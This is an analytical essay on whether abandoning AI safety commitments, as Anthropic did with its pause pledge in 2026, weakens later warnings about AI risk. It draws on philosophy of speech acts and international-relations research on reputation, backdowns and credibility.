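# Whether Abandoned Safety Commitments Weaken Later Warnings About AI Risk

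## What promises, warnings and credibility are

AI companies and governments have publicly promised to limit the risks of artificial intelligence. Several have since loosened or dropped those promises, and some of those now issue graver warnings than before. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, did both within a year. Its safety policy of September 2023 contained a pause commitment, under which Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to slow down and warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the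 entire internet. The question is whether someone who saw the February change should believe the September warning less, and if so, how much less.

### Promises, threats and warnings

A promise commits the speaker to doing something the hearer wants, while a threat commits the speaker to doing something the hearer does not want, usually unless the hearer meets a demand. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, an article on the ethics of threats between states, treats a threat as both a commitment by the speaker, like a promise, and an attempt to get the hearer to act, like an order. A warning is a statement that a danger exists, and it need not commit the speaker to anything. A mechanic who tells a customer that her brakes will fail within the month is warning her about something he does not control. If he tells her that he will keep the car until she pays, he is threatening her, and he can choose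 whether to do it.

Philosophers of language call this a difference in "direction of fit". *Speech Acts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with an example that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes to the grocery store with his wife's shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but they serve different purposes. If the cart doesn't match the husband's list, the mistake is in the cart, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A promise resembles the shopping list, because the speaker has to make the world match the words. A warning resembles the detective's list, because whether it is right depends on the facts, so a warning can be true even if the person giving it is a hypocrite.

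The separation is less clear for AI companies than for mechanics, because the companies build the technology they warn about. Amodei's forecast rests on how fast AI capabilities are improving, and Anthropic is one of the firms improving them. If every firm slowed down, the forecast might turn out false, which is the purpose of making it. Still, no single company's record is enough to establish what a swarm of agents can do.

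Promises also express intentions, while warnings express beliefs, so an insincere promise misrepresents what the speaker means to do and an insincere warning misrepresents what the speaker thinks is true. People can promise only future things that are under their control, but they can warn about anything. Safety commitments can cover things a company does not fully control. In its announcement of the February change, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the strongest safeguards in its old policy might be impossible to put in place without collective action. When a company fails to deliver something it never had the power to deliver, the failure shows more about its poor judgement in making promises than about its willingness to make sacrifices.

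The words alone do not always show which of these acts a speaker has performed. "You'll be more punctual in the future", for example, can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Safety policies have the same ambiguity. In its old policy, Anthropic described the document as a "public commitment", but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has called the commitment to pause implied. Williams and Freund note that others consider it stronger than that. Disagreement about what Anthropic promised leads to disagreement about whether it broke its word.

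A single text can also combine warnings, promises and requests. In his essay, Amodei warns about swarms, promises to give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access inside Anthropic ("embedded evaluators"), and asks other companies and governments to follow. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* that warnings themselves mix, in varying proportions, claims of knowledge, relevance and action, which are roughly claims about what is going to happen, why the hearer should care, and what the hearer should do. Someone can consistently accept that AI agents are becoming dangerous, doubt that Anthropic will keep its promise about evaluators, and think a slowdown is a bad idea, so asking whether people "believe Anthropic" combines separate questions.

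### Credibility and reputation

Credibility here means the degree to which an audience believes a particular statement when the speaker makes it. Reputation is a belief about an actor's lasting character, formed from its past conduct. People often use the words interchangeably, but a speaker with a bad reputation can still be credible on a particular occasion. Suppose a man known for inventing excuses comes into the office coughing, with soot on his sleeve, and says the stairwell is full of smoke. His colleagues believe him and leave the building, though their opinion of his character hasn't changed.

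Dominik Jarczewski (2025) explains why in *Wiser Together*. He defines epistemic reputation as an actor's standing in a community, based on how its members rate the actor's beliefs, abilities and intellectual virtues. Such a reputation is evidence about the source of a claim, and other evidence can defeat it. He draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's list of five things a layperson can use to judge between two supposed experts who disagree: the arguments each one gives, the agreement of other experts, the appraisals of people who assess experts, each one's interests and biases, and each one's track record. Past conduct bears mainly on track record. The soot on the sleeve, by contrast, is direct evidence of the danger.

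Reputation matters most when direct evidence is scarce. Jarczewski observes that when hearers have little access to information, a speaker's reputation may be all they have to go on. Most people are in that position with AI laboratories, because they cannot run the models or read the incident logs. Jarczewski works out his theory for individuals and leaves its adaptation to groups for later. A company is a harder case because its thousands of employees know different things. Scholars of international relations dispute how much weight audiences actually give to an actor's record. Some hold that observers look to a state's past actions, others that they look to its present power and interests.

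An actor also has more than one reputation. A reputation for resolve is the belief that the actor will do what it says it will do, even if it has to give up a lot to do so. A reputation for honesty is the belief that its statements match what it knows and intends. A reputation for competence is the belief that it tends to be right about risks. Jarczewski sets two conditions for learning anything from a speaker. The speaker must have reached the right belief, which corresponds to competence, and must then pass it on properly, which corresponds to honesty. He does not list resolve, since a speaker doesn't need it to tell someone a fact.

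A person can fail to keep promises and still be honest and competent. Suppose a doctor tells his patients every January that he is giving up smoking, and by March he is smoking again. They stop believing the announcement, but they have no reason to think that he misreads X-rays, and if he struggled each time, they have no reason to call him a liar. They can still believe him when he tells them that smoking causes lung cancer. He would lose his reputation for honesty if they learned that he had ordered a year's supply of cigarettes on the morning of an announcement. He would lose his reputation for competence if he repeatedly missed tumours, even if he was honest and had quit for good. A patient may still object that a man who really believed in the danger would have stopped. That is an inference from the doctor's conduct to his beliefs, and critics of AI companies have to defend the same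 inference.

Much of the research that might help here is about resolve. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books on the subject, criticizes the field for focusing narrowly on reputation for resolve and neglecting other kinds. That focus makes sense for threats, since a threat is empty if the speaker will not accept the consequences of carrying it out. But the credibility of a warning depends on the speaker's honesty and competence, so findings about states that backed down in a crisis do not apply to AI warnings without further argument.

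A warner's competence is hard to judge because it is hard to decide when they have been wrong. People can reasonably respond to an assertion by asking "How do you know?", but not to a conjecture, because it makes no claim to knowledge. Amodei described his forecast about the internet as a "worry" about what "could" happen. If 12 months pass without such an event, his critics will say he was wrong, and he can fairly answer that he never said it would happen.

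### How a commitment ends

Commitments end in at least four ways, and each gives an observer something different to go on.

The most obvious way to abandon a commitment is to breach it, which means breaking it while it is still in force. For example, a company commits a breach if it releases a model without the tests its own policy requires. A breach damages the company's reputation for resolve and, if the company hides it, its reputation for honesty as well.

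In an open revision, the actor announces that it is changing the commitment and gives its reasons. Anthropic presented the February change this way, calling the policy a "living document" and saying that it faced a collective-action problem, a situation in which all would gain from restraint but each loses by restraining itself alone. The company also keeps a public list of versions, which shows three further revisions between April and May 2026, each with its changes marked. Anyone who reads the list can see what the policy now requires, which counts in favour of the company's honesty.

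It may not settle the matter, because a speaker can withdraw a claim alone, but withdrawing a promise ordinarily takes the consent of the person who received it. When a commitment is made to the public, there is no such person. Nobody could release Anthropic from its pause commitment, so anyone who had relied on it could see the revision as a breach with advance notice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely did see it as having broken its commitments.

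Strictly speaking, a backdown is a failure to carry out a threat or commitment when the occasion arises. Anthropic said it aimed to restructure the policy before its models reached the levels where the hardest requirements applied, so by its own account the occasion had not yet come. A sceptic can reply that a promise dropped shortly before it becomes hard to keep is not worth much more than one broken when it falls due.

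An escape clause is the part of a commitment that states when its maker may weaken or drop it. Anthropic's policy had one from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. An actor that uses such a clause has literally kept its word, but its audience can recognize this only if it noticed the clause, and Anthropic's was in a footnote. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

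They also see a danger in invoking the escape clause. They describe three options Anthropic had: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and invoke the clause, or drop it openly. Invoking the clause, they argue, would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. They prefer dropping the commitment openly. If they are right, keeping a commitment on paper can make a company less honest about danger, and the audience for its warnings needs that honesty. The argument assumes that a company is under less pressure to play down risk once it has dropped its commitment, though it still has products to sell.

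Finally, a new government or chief executive may reverse a predecessor's commitment. Observers who attach reputations to individuals will say that the new leader never promised anything, but those who attach them to institutions may conclude that a country's commitments last only until the next election, and trust its next commitment less. The excuse that a new leader never made the promise is available mostly to governments. Amodei, for example, led Anthropic both when it made the pause commitment and when it dropped it.

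### Who warns, and who listens

The warnings at issue come from companies, their staff and governments. Companies warn mostly through their chief executives. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that the September call came from the heads of two competing firms. Staff sometimes join their employers in giving warnings. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Other warnings from staff are directed against their employers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry,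 accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". When a company abandons a pledge, that gives little reason to doubt someone who resigns from the company in protest.

Meyer and colleagues, who study warnings of war, distinguish warnings that reach a government from outside, through journalists and non-governmental organisations, from those that come from its own diplomats and intelligence analysts. *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019), an account of the same research, lists the relationship between source and recipient among the few factors that shape whether a warning persuades. A warning from the head of an AI company fits neither category well, because he has inside knowledge of the danger but is an outsider to the government, with a commercial interest in its decision.

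Each audience uses a warning to decide something different. The public mostly has to decide whether to worry, and domestic politicians whether to legislate. Allies (friendly governments or companies inclined to cooperate) have to decide whether to join in. Rivals (competing companies or hostile states) have to decide whether the warner is trying to slow them down while it carries on. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that a country needs more than military strength to persuade "enemies or allies" that it would fight abroad, because it must also convey its intentions. Anyone who asks others to show restraint must likewise convey their own intentions.

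These audiences also see the speaker differently. Jarczewski points out that an actor can be recognised as an expert in one social circle but not in another, and the reactions to Anthropic's February change support this. Mowshowitz found some observers ready to dismiss AI laboratories' safety commitments altogether. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. A rival laboratory might agree with Williams and Freund on every point, accept that the danger is real, and still refuse to slow down because it doubts that Anthropic would do the same.

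## The argument that past backdowns do not matter

The rival laboratory's doubt rests on the assumption that an actor who has given way once will probably give way again. American governments assumed throughout the Cold War that foreigners judged them this way, and the fear of looking weak helped take them into Korea and keep them in Vietnam. Since the 1990s a handful of political scientists have searched diplomatic records for evidence that leaders judge one another by past backdowns, and have found very little. If they are right, an actor that breaks its word loses much less credibility than it fears.

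### Schelling on interdependent commitments

Thomas Schelling gave the assumption its best-known form. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he wrote that the United States had committed itself to many distant places mainly because "our threats are interdependent". If it failed to react in one place, the Soviet Union would not believe that it would react in another. He argued that the US could not let the Soviets have California and still persuade them that Oregon, Florida and eventually Cambridge, Massachusetts, were off limits. He also wrote that the US had lost thirty thousand lives in Korea "to save face", and he thought the war was worth it because it preserved Soviet expectations about what Americans would do elsewhere.

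By face he meant a country's reputation for action, not its pride, which he called frivolous to protect. He thought protecting that reputation could justify some sacrifice and risk, but not on every occasion. He also doubted that the US could stake its reputation on Pakistan as convincingly as on Great Britain.

Scholars disagree about how general Schelling meant the claim to be. In a 1997 survey of research on deterrence, Paul Huth attributed to him a "strong interdependence of commitments", the view that a state's behaviour across a wide range of places powerfully shapes what potential attackers expect of it. Huth found weak support for this view. Mitton (2015) replies in *Selling Schelling Short* that Huth and later critics turned remarks about one rivalry into a law about all states. When Schelling wrote about bargaining in general, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he treated reputation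 as a tactic that works in some situations and fails in others. A union that bargains with many employers can plausibly tell one of them that a concession would hurt it with the rest, but an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot make that argument. Schelling used the term continuous negotiation for cases where the same two parties expect to keep meeting, as the Americans and the Soviets did. Each can then tell the other that conceding now would weaken its position next time.

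Mitton is right that Schelling never said reputation overrides everything else. But even the narrower reading includes the bold claim that American conduct in Korea would change Soviet beliefs about Berlin, which historians can check. Ted Hopf tested a similar claim and reported that Soviet leaders drew no lessons about Europe or East Asia from US conduct in the Third World. American officials believed the strong version, regardless of where it came from. Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, warned that if America's commitment became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions leading to "our ruin". Schelling had at first supported limited involvement in Vietnam, but by 1967 he thought it required too much sacrifice and wanted the US to leave.

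### Press's current-calculus view

Press, in *What causes credibility?* (2001), tested the assumption against a rival explanation, which he later named "current calculus".

Press argues that a leader who receives a threat needs to know whether the adversary will carry it out this time. The adversary will do so only if it has the power to and the goal matters enough to it. Power and interests change from one dispute to the next, and a country that gives up a trading post may still fight for its capital. A leader who wants to predict what the adversary will do should therefore look at the forces and stakes in the current dispute, and the risk of war gives him a strong reason to examine them carefully. Press concludes that leaders judge each crisis on its own. They believe a threat if the adversary has enough strength and weighty interests at stake, and disbelieve it if either is missing, regardless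 of whether the adversary has kept its word in the past.

To test this, Press had to find out how leaders reasoned in private. As HuffPost noted, he used official transcripts and declassified memos instead of public statements, which politicians make to persuade. For the Cold War, he worked in American and British archives. He looked for signs of whether officials judged Soviet threats by what Moscow had done before or by the current balance of power and interests.

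Press's earliest cases come from the 1930s, when Britain and France let Germany send troops into the Rhineland in 1936, annex Austria in March 1938 and take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia that autumn. If the past-actions view is correct, German leaders should have pointed to each retreat as a reason to expect the next. But according to The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, they paid little attention to the Allies' passivity over the Rhineland before annexing Austria, and at Munich Hitler seemed equally uninterested in how the Allies had behaved over Austria. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

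The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Hitler. In 1939, as he prepared to invade Poland, he told his generals that their enemies were "worms" and that he had seen them at Munich. The remark doesn't prove much, because a leader rousing his generals for an invasion may not be telling them his actual calculations. The 1930s are also a poor test of the two theories. By 1939 the Allies had both a record of backing down and a worsening military position, so both theories predict that Hitler would dismiss their threats. Choosing between them depends on which reason German leaders gave in the surviving documents.

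Berlin is a much better test because the theories make opposite predictions there. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly threatened to cut off NATO's access to West Berlin, but he let his deadlines pass without acting. If backdowns destroy credibility, American and British officials should have taken each new threat less seriously than the last. If power and interests determine credibility, Soviet credibility should have grown. Press found that it did. Western officials judged the threats by whether Khrushchev could carry them out and whether doing so would serve his interests, not by his lapsed deadlines.

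When the US discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, many of the same American officials had to guess how Khrushchev would respond if they used force against the island. They expected an immediate Soviet attack on Berlin, although he had backed down over the city for four years.

The same officials worried constantly about their own reputations. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes Press on how odd it is that leaders take care to keep their commitments because they expect adversaries to track their record, when they don't track their adversaries' records themselves. The magazine suggests that leaders may assume their opponents are more aggressive and irrational than they really are. If so, leaders would think they must constantly protect their own record, and they would take little comfort from an enemy's retreat.

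Press used the argument in a policy debate during the Syrian civil war. President Obama had said in August 2012 that the use of chemical weapons would cross a "red line". When reports of their use emerged the next spring, several senators demanded intervention to protect American credibility. Press and his colleague Jennifer Lind replied, in an article summarised in Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013), that it "strains credulity" to imagine that North Korea would take American reluctance in Syria as permission to conquer a major US ally.

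### Mercer on rivals and allies

Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), also concludes that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for, but he argues from psychology. Press thinks that leaders in a crisis ignore their adversaries' records, whereas Mercer thinks that they judge one another's characters, but in a lopsided way.

Observers can explain a state's behaviour by its character or by its circumstances. They might say that Russia gave way because it is timid, or because its army was in ruins. The second explanation implies that most states in Russia's place would have done the same. Only the explanation by character supports a prediction about the next crisis, since the army may have recovered by then. Mercer holds that a state has a reputation only once observers have explained its behaviour by character and used that explanation to predict what it will do next.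 He argues that observers explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstance.

Under Mercer's theory, Germany and France would interpret Russia's behaviour before 1914 differently, because Germany was its rival and France its ally. If Russia backs down in a quarrel with Germany, the Germans get what they wanted, attribute the retreat to circumstance and do not count on a second one. If Russia stands firm, the Germans are frustrated, blame Russian stubbornness and expect more of it. The French want Russia to stand firm, so when it does, they decide that it had little choice and feel no surer of its help next time. When it backs down, they are dismayed and conclude that Russia is unreliable. A state can therefore get a reputation for resolve among its rivals and for weakness among its allies, but seldom the reverse.

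So the theory is much less reassuring about friends than about enemies. Anyone who wanted an AI company to keep a safety pledge is in the same position as the French and will tend to blame the company's character when it drops the pledge.

Mercer tested the theory on three crises before the First World War: the first Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Agadir crisis of 1911. He found that backing down did not lead a state's adversaries to discount its credibility. Leaders still feared for their reputations, but Mercer wrote in a 2013 article that "their worries were often mistaken" (excerpted in Appel, 2013, *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*).

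The Bosnian crisis also shows how hard it is to tell Mercer's theory from Press's. Russia accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1909, less than four years after losing a war to Japan. If Germans blamed the retreat on Russian weakness, they may have done so because they welcomed it, as Mercer would say, or because Russia was weak. The reaction of France, Russia's ally, can help separate the two theories. Mercer's predicts that the French would blame Russia's character for the retreat, while under Press's they would have no reason to see it differently from the Germans.

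Mercer adds an example from 1950. When North Korea attacked the South, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that American credibility was at stake. But in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*, Mercer says the French feared that American resolve might drag them into a major war over territory of little strategic value. The US gained a reputation for resolve with an ally because the French did not want that much firmness. This fits the theory, which depends on whether the observer likes the behaviour, since allies don't always like the same things.

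*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) examines how militant Islamists perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s on. It disputes Mercer's claim that observers do not read weakness into an act they welcome, and argues that the militants' biases undercut a superpower's reputation for resolve even when it stood firm. If that is right, some rivals do hold a retreat against a state, but the state cannot repair the damage by fighting on. The article therefore still supports Mercer's advice not to fight for reputation.

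Shiping Tang goes further than Press or Mercer and argues that a reputation for resolve cannot form between states at all. His reason is anarchy, the international relations term for the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their promises or protect them. Under anarchy, it is safer for a government to assume that a rival will fight, because it may lose a war if it wrongly takes the rival for a coward. It is also safer to assume that an ally will not help, since a government that wrongly relies on one may have to fight alone. If every government reasons like this, past conduct does not change what it expects. But governments are not always so cautious. They build their defences around alliances, and they sometimes start wars because they expect the other side to give in.

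### Threats that were believed and still failed

A state that always carries out its threats may still not get what it wants. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), studied the threats that the US made in crises between 1945 and 2007 to force other states to change their behaviour, and found that it always followed through. Yet since the end of the Cold War these threats have failed more often than they have worked. The targets should have conceded if such a record made threats effective.

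Saddam Hussein is her clearest example. Before the 2003 invasion, he considered how the US had behaved in earlier conflicts and expected it to act against him, but he still refused its demands. He believed the threat, so a lack of credibility cannot explain why it failed.

She explains the failure by dividing resolve into three parts: willingness to start military action, willingness to accept losses once it is under way, and willingness to inflict heavy violence on the opponent. Bombing demands little of a country as powerful as the US, so when the US carries out a threat to bomb, it shows that it will start a fight but reveals little about whether it will finish one. In Libya in 2011, it was ready to begin an air campaign but not to accept heavy losses or escalate very far. Saddam, on her account, thought the Americans would attack but would not accept the losses or inflict the violence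 needed to remove him.

Her finding weakens the idea that the US must carry out every threat for its later threats to work. It is weaker evidence about backdowns, because a record that contains none cannot show what effect one would have had. Her explanation also leaves room for reputation, since Saddam must have had some reason to doubt American staying power. Harvey and Mitton (2015), in *Fighting for Credibility*, trace his doubts partly to 1991, when American forces drove his army out of Kuwait and did not go on to Baghdad. Pfundstein Chamberlain could largely accept this, since she grants that a state's general record probably influences how others assess it and criticizes only the narrower belief that one unfulfilled threat will make the next one fail.

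### Whether estimates of present interests contain the past

Harvey and Mitton think the sceptics refuted a theory nobody holds. The two know of no prominent deterrence theorist who has claimed that past behaviour alone determines credibility. They agree that fighting solely for a reputation is foolish. They also doubt that crises from the early 1900s, or between two nuclear superpowers, can settle what the US should do about a small state such as Syria. Their main objection is that Press and Mercer treat power and interests as if leaders could observe them directly. How much an enemy cares about an island can't be counted the way its tanks can. Asking won't help, since governments have good reason to exaggerate, so their past behaviour is one of the few sources of evidence.

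A small calculation shows how this could mislead a historian. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to care a lot or a little about its distant territories. A government that cares a lot stands firm in 90 percent of disputes, and one that cares a little does so in 30 percent. The observer therefore expects the government to stand firm with a probability of 60 percent. The government then backs down. Because a government that cares little is seven times as likely to back down, the observer lowers the probability that this one cares a lot from 50 to 12.5 percent. The probability that it will stand firm next time falls to 37.5 percent. In the next crisis, the observer's advisers say that the government has little interest in the territory, and nobody mentions the earlier dispute. A historian reading the minutes would count this as evidence for current calculus, although the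 earlier retreat caused the entire change.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo make this objection in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, where they point out that past actions can shape leaders' estimates without the leaders ever discussing them. The Falklands War of 1982 shows how it can happen. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from British conduct since the Suez crisis of 1956, and most recently over Rhodesia, that Britain settled colonial disputes by negotiation and would not use force. After the invasion, Argentine officials simply insisted that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A study that began with the invasion would have found no mention of Suez. (Britain did fight, so the inference was wrong, but it still contributed to the war.)

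The other difficulty is that leaders choose which crises to enter. A state with a reputation for firmness faces fewer challenges, and those it does face come from opponents who care enough to try anyway. A state with a reputation for weakness may face larger demands, some so large that even a weak state has to refuse. Once a crisis has started, the two may stand firm about equally often. A researcher who studied only crises might then conclude that reputation makes no difference, even though it affected which crises occurred. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, warn that such selection effects are substantial in research on reputation.

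Press foresaw part of the first objection. He accepts that if a leader used an adversary's history to work out its interests, that would be evidence that reputation matters, but he reports that the leaders he studied did not refer to that history when they judged threats. Their silence is some evidence for his view, because these officials constantly talked about their own reputations and so were familiar with the idea.

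The Berlin case is a better reply. If each lapsed deadline had lowered Western estimates of how much Khrushchev cared about the city, his threats should have become less credible, whether or not anyone mentioned the deadlines. Instead, they became more credible. Growing Soviet power may have more than offset any credibility he lost by backing down, so the case doesn't rule out a small effect, but it is very hard to reconcile with a large one.

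Press answers the problem of selection less fully. In the passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, he says that past behaviour does not drive a country's credibility "at least during crises". That qualification keeps his claim within his evidence, but it leaves open whether an earlier retreat helped cause the crisis. Yet he draws a much broader lesson, quoted by Dartmouth, that countries that fought wars to build a reputation for resolve wasted vast sums of money and thousands of lives. If a reputation for firmness prevents some challenges, those wars may have had a benefit that his method could not detect.

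Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo analyzed statistics on two centuries of disputes and found that states which had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that they counted who had won and lost earlier disputes but never measured what anyone believed about the winners' resolve. Their results may therefore show only that states which are good at winning get into fewer disputes.

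## The evidence that past conduct does matter

Studies of crises miss the challenges that a reputation prevents, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, counted how often countries were challenged at all. If Press is right, an earlier retreat should not change how often a country is challenged.

### Two centuries of disputes

Their main source is a standard catalogue of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and shows of force to border violations and fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether either country had started a dispute against the other, and which one. They needed to know who started it because a government that has just backed down may start a dispute to repair its image. If they had counted every dispute a country took part in, they might have mistaken its own aggression for challenges from others.

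They counted a country as having backed down only if it yielded to its opponent without using force, and as having shown resolve only if it fought and got everything it wanted. They left out stalemates, compromises and lost wars, because observers could draw either lesson from them. Egypt lost its war with Israel in 1973, for example, but attacking a stronger enemy made it look determined. Each backdown scored 1 in the following year and lost a tenth of a point every year after that, so it counted for nothing after a decade.

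A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Part of that gap exists because some countries get into more disputes of every kind, which gives them more chances both to yield and to attract challengers. But when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for how many disputes a country had been in over the previous decade, along with military strength, distance, alliances and type of government, the risk was still more than double. The effect also held when they used a different catalogue of crises, and when they compared each pair of countries only with its own history. Winning also reduced the risk of a challenge, though the effect was smaller. A country with no military victory in ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

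The risk is small even when doubled. The catalogue averages about a dozen disputes a year worldwide, so most countries that back down face no dispute with most other countries in the following year. The effect is also smaller than that of many of the power and interest variables that Press's side of the debate emphasises. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that backing down does no harm, or with Mercer's prediction that rivals will attribute a retreat to circumstances and not expect another.

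Some of the challenges came from countries other than the one that had won the concession. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo removed the country that had won it from the analysis, the increase in risk fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent. Governments that had only watched the dispute also seem to have learned from it, but less than the one that took part.

Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that the study never measured beliefs, and points out in War on the Rocks that reputation could explain the numbers only if governments all over the world looked at a dispute, drew the same conclusion from it, and applied that conclusion years later to a different dispute. The original dispute might be a war or an argument about fishing rights, and often the parties themselves can't agree on who won.

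She asks for more agreement among governments than necessary, since an average effect needs only enough of them to lean the same way. Her explanation, that countries that are good at winning get left alone, fits the victories better than the backdowns, because a country that yields without a fight has not shown how well it fights. But some other weakness could still explain both a backdown and a later challenge. A divided cabinet or an empty treasury, for example, might cause a country to yield one year and tempt a challenger the next, even if the challenger never considered the earlier retreat. The standard index of national capabilities, which combines population, economic and military measures, would miss such weaknesses.

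### What people infer from a record

Experiments can supply the missing measurement by asking people what they believe. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge cases that differ at random in many features at once, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the answer. To judge a country's resolve, members of the American public relied heavily on its capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, the signals it had sent and its past actions. The respondents used both past conduct and present interests, which is evidence against treating the two as rival explanations.

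The researchers also ran a related experiment on people who make such decisions for a living, using a sample of 89 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament (Kertzer 2019). Much like the American public, the politicians responded to costly signals (acts whose consequences would deter an insincere speaker from imitating them) and expected democracies to be less resolved than autocracies. Agreement on those two points does not establish that politicians give past conduct the same weight as the public does.

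Renshon, Dafoe and Huth isolated the effect of a country's past conduct more directly in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*. In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans through an online labour market and described a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries, A and B. Some respondents read that A had stood firm in past disputes with B, and others that it had backed down. They also randomly varied whether A's current leader had been in office during those disputes, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Respondents then estimated how likely A was to back down in the current dispute.

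The quantity of interest, which they call θ (theta), is the difference that the record makes to the chance of firmness:

θ = P(A stands firm now, given that it stood firm before) − P(A stands firm now, given that it backed down before)

Respondents put the chance that A would stand firm at 80 percent after a firm record and 35 percent after a weak one. The difference, θ, was 45 percentage points; it would be zero if observers ignored the record. It was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker, or evenly matched.

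The effect is huge, but it need not be a mistake. Suppose again that a country is equally likely to be the firm kind, which stands firm in 90 percent of disputes, or the soft kind, which does so in 30 percent. After seeing A stand firm twice, an observer should be 90 percent sure that A is the firm kind and see an 84 percent chance that it will stand firm again. After seeing A back down twice, the observer should be 98 percent sure that A is the soft kind and see a 31 percent chance that it will stand firm next time. Other assumptions would give different figures, but careful reasoning could easily produce the respondents' 80 and 35 percent.

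Respondents in the first experiment knew almost nothing about A except its record and its strength. In particular, they did not know how badly it wanted the territory, and people with so little information will use whatever they have. Renshon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in February 2015, with a detailed scenario adapted from a real war game. In it, Iran has walked out of nuclear talks and blamed the United States for a bombing at one of Iran's nuclear facilities. Terrorists backed by Iran have killed American tourists and nuclear scientists in another country, and the US has blockaded the Straits of Hormuz. Respondents also had their own opinions about Iran, and the passage about its past conduct was a small part of what they read. That passage still raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32 to 66 percent. The effect was 34 points, down from 45 in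 the first experiment, which is roughly what one would expect if the other information reduced the influence of the record but came far from eliminating it.

Participants in these experiments faced no danger if they guessed wrong. Press thinks this is crucial, because the danger of war makes leaders study the forces and stakes in front of them. Renshon and colleagues agree that leaders probably reason more carefully than the public when the stakes are high, but they expect careful observers to use the record of past conduct more intelligently, not to ignore it. They suspect their experiments understate its effect on real leaders. A survey of the public can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that people readily draw conclusions about character from a retreat, which makes it harder to believe that such conclusions never form.

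A record can also matter because of what each side believes the other believes. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* (Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul, 2021) gives an example from Berlin. Khrushchev had exaggerated Soviet missile strength in the years before the crisis, and American talk of a "missile gap" convinced him that Washington believed it was behind, so he increased the pressure over the city. The Americans did not believe this, and they let him know by leaking intelligence to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. Khrushchev backed down. He had known the true balance of missiles all along, so the leak changed only his belief about what the Americans believed.

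Beliefs about beliefs can also magnify a reputation. If A stands firm, B may decide that A is resolute and become readier to yield. A, expecting this, has more reason to stand firm next time, and B can see that too. In a survey experiment on "quasi-elites", respondents meant to resemble policymakers more closely than the general public does, Dafoe and colleagues estimated that beliefs about beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the effect of reputation.

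A large part of the effect of a reputation for resolve may therefore depend on a contest in which each side stands firmer when it expects the other to back down. Warnings about a danger in the world involve no such contest, since whether a flood comes does not depend on whether people believe the forecast. That part of the effect should disappear when people are deciding whether to believe a warning. It could return when the speaker asks competitors to slow down together, because each has to guess what the others expect it to do.

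### Broken agreements

The countries in these disputes gave in to an opponent's demands. A company that drops a safety commitment usually acts more like a country leaving a treaty. It announces that the old terms no longer apply, gives its reasons, and may cite a clause that allowed it to withdraw.

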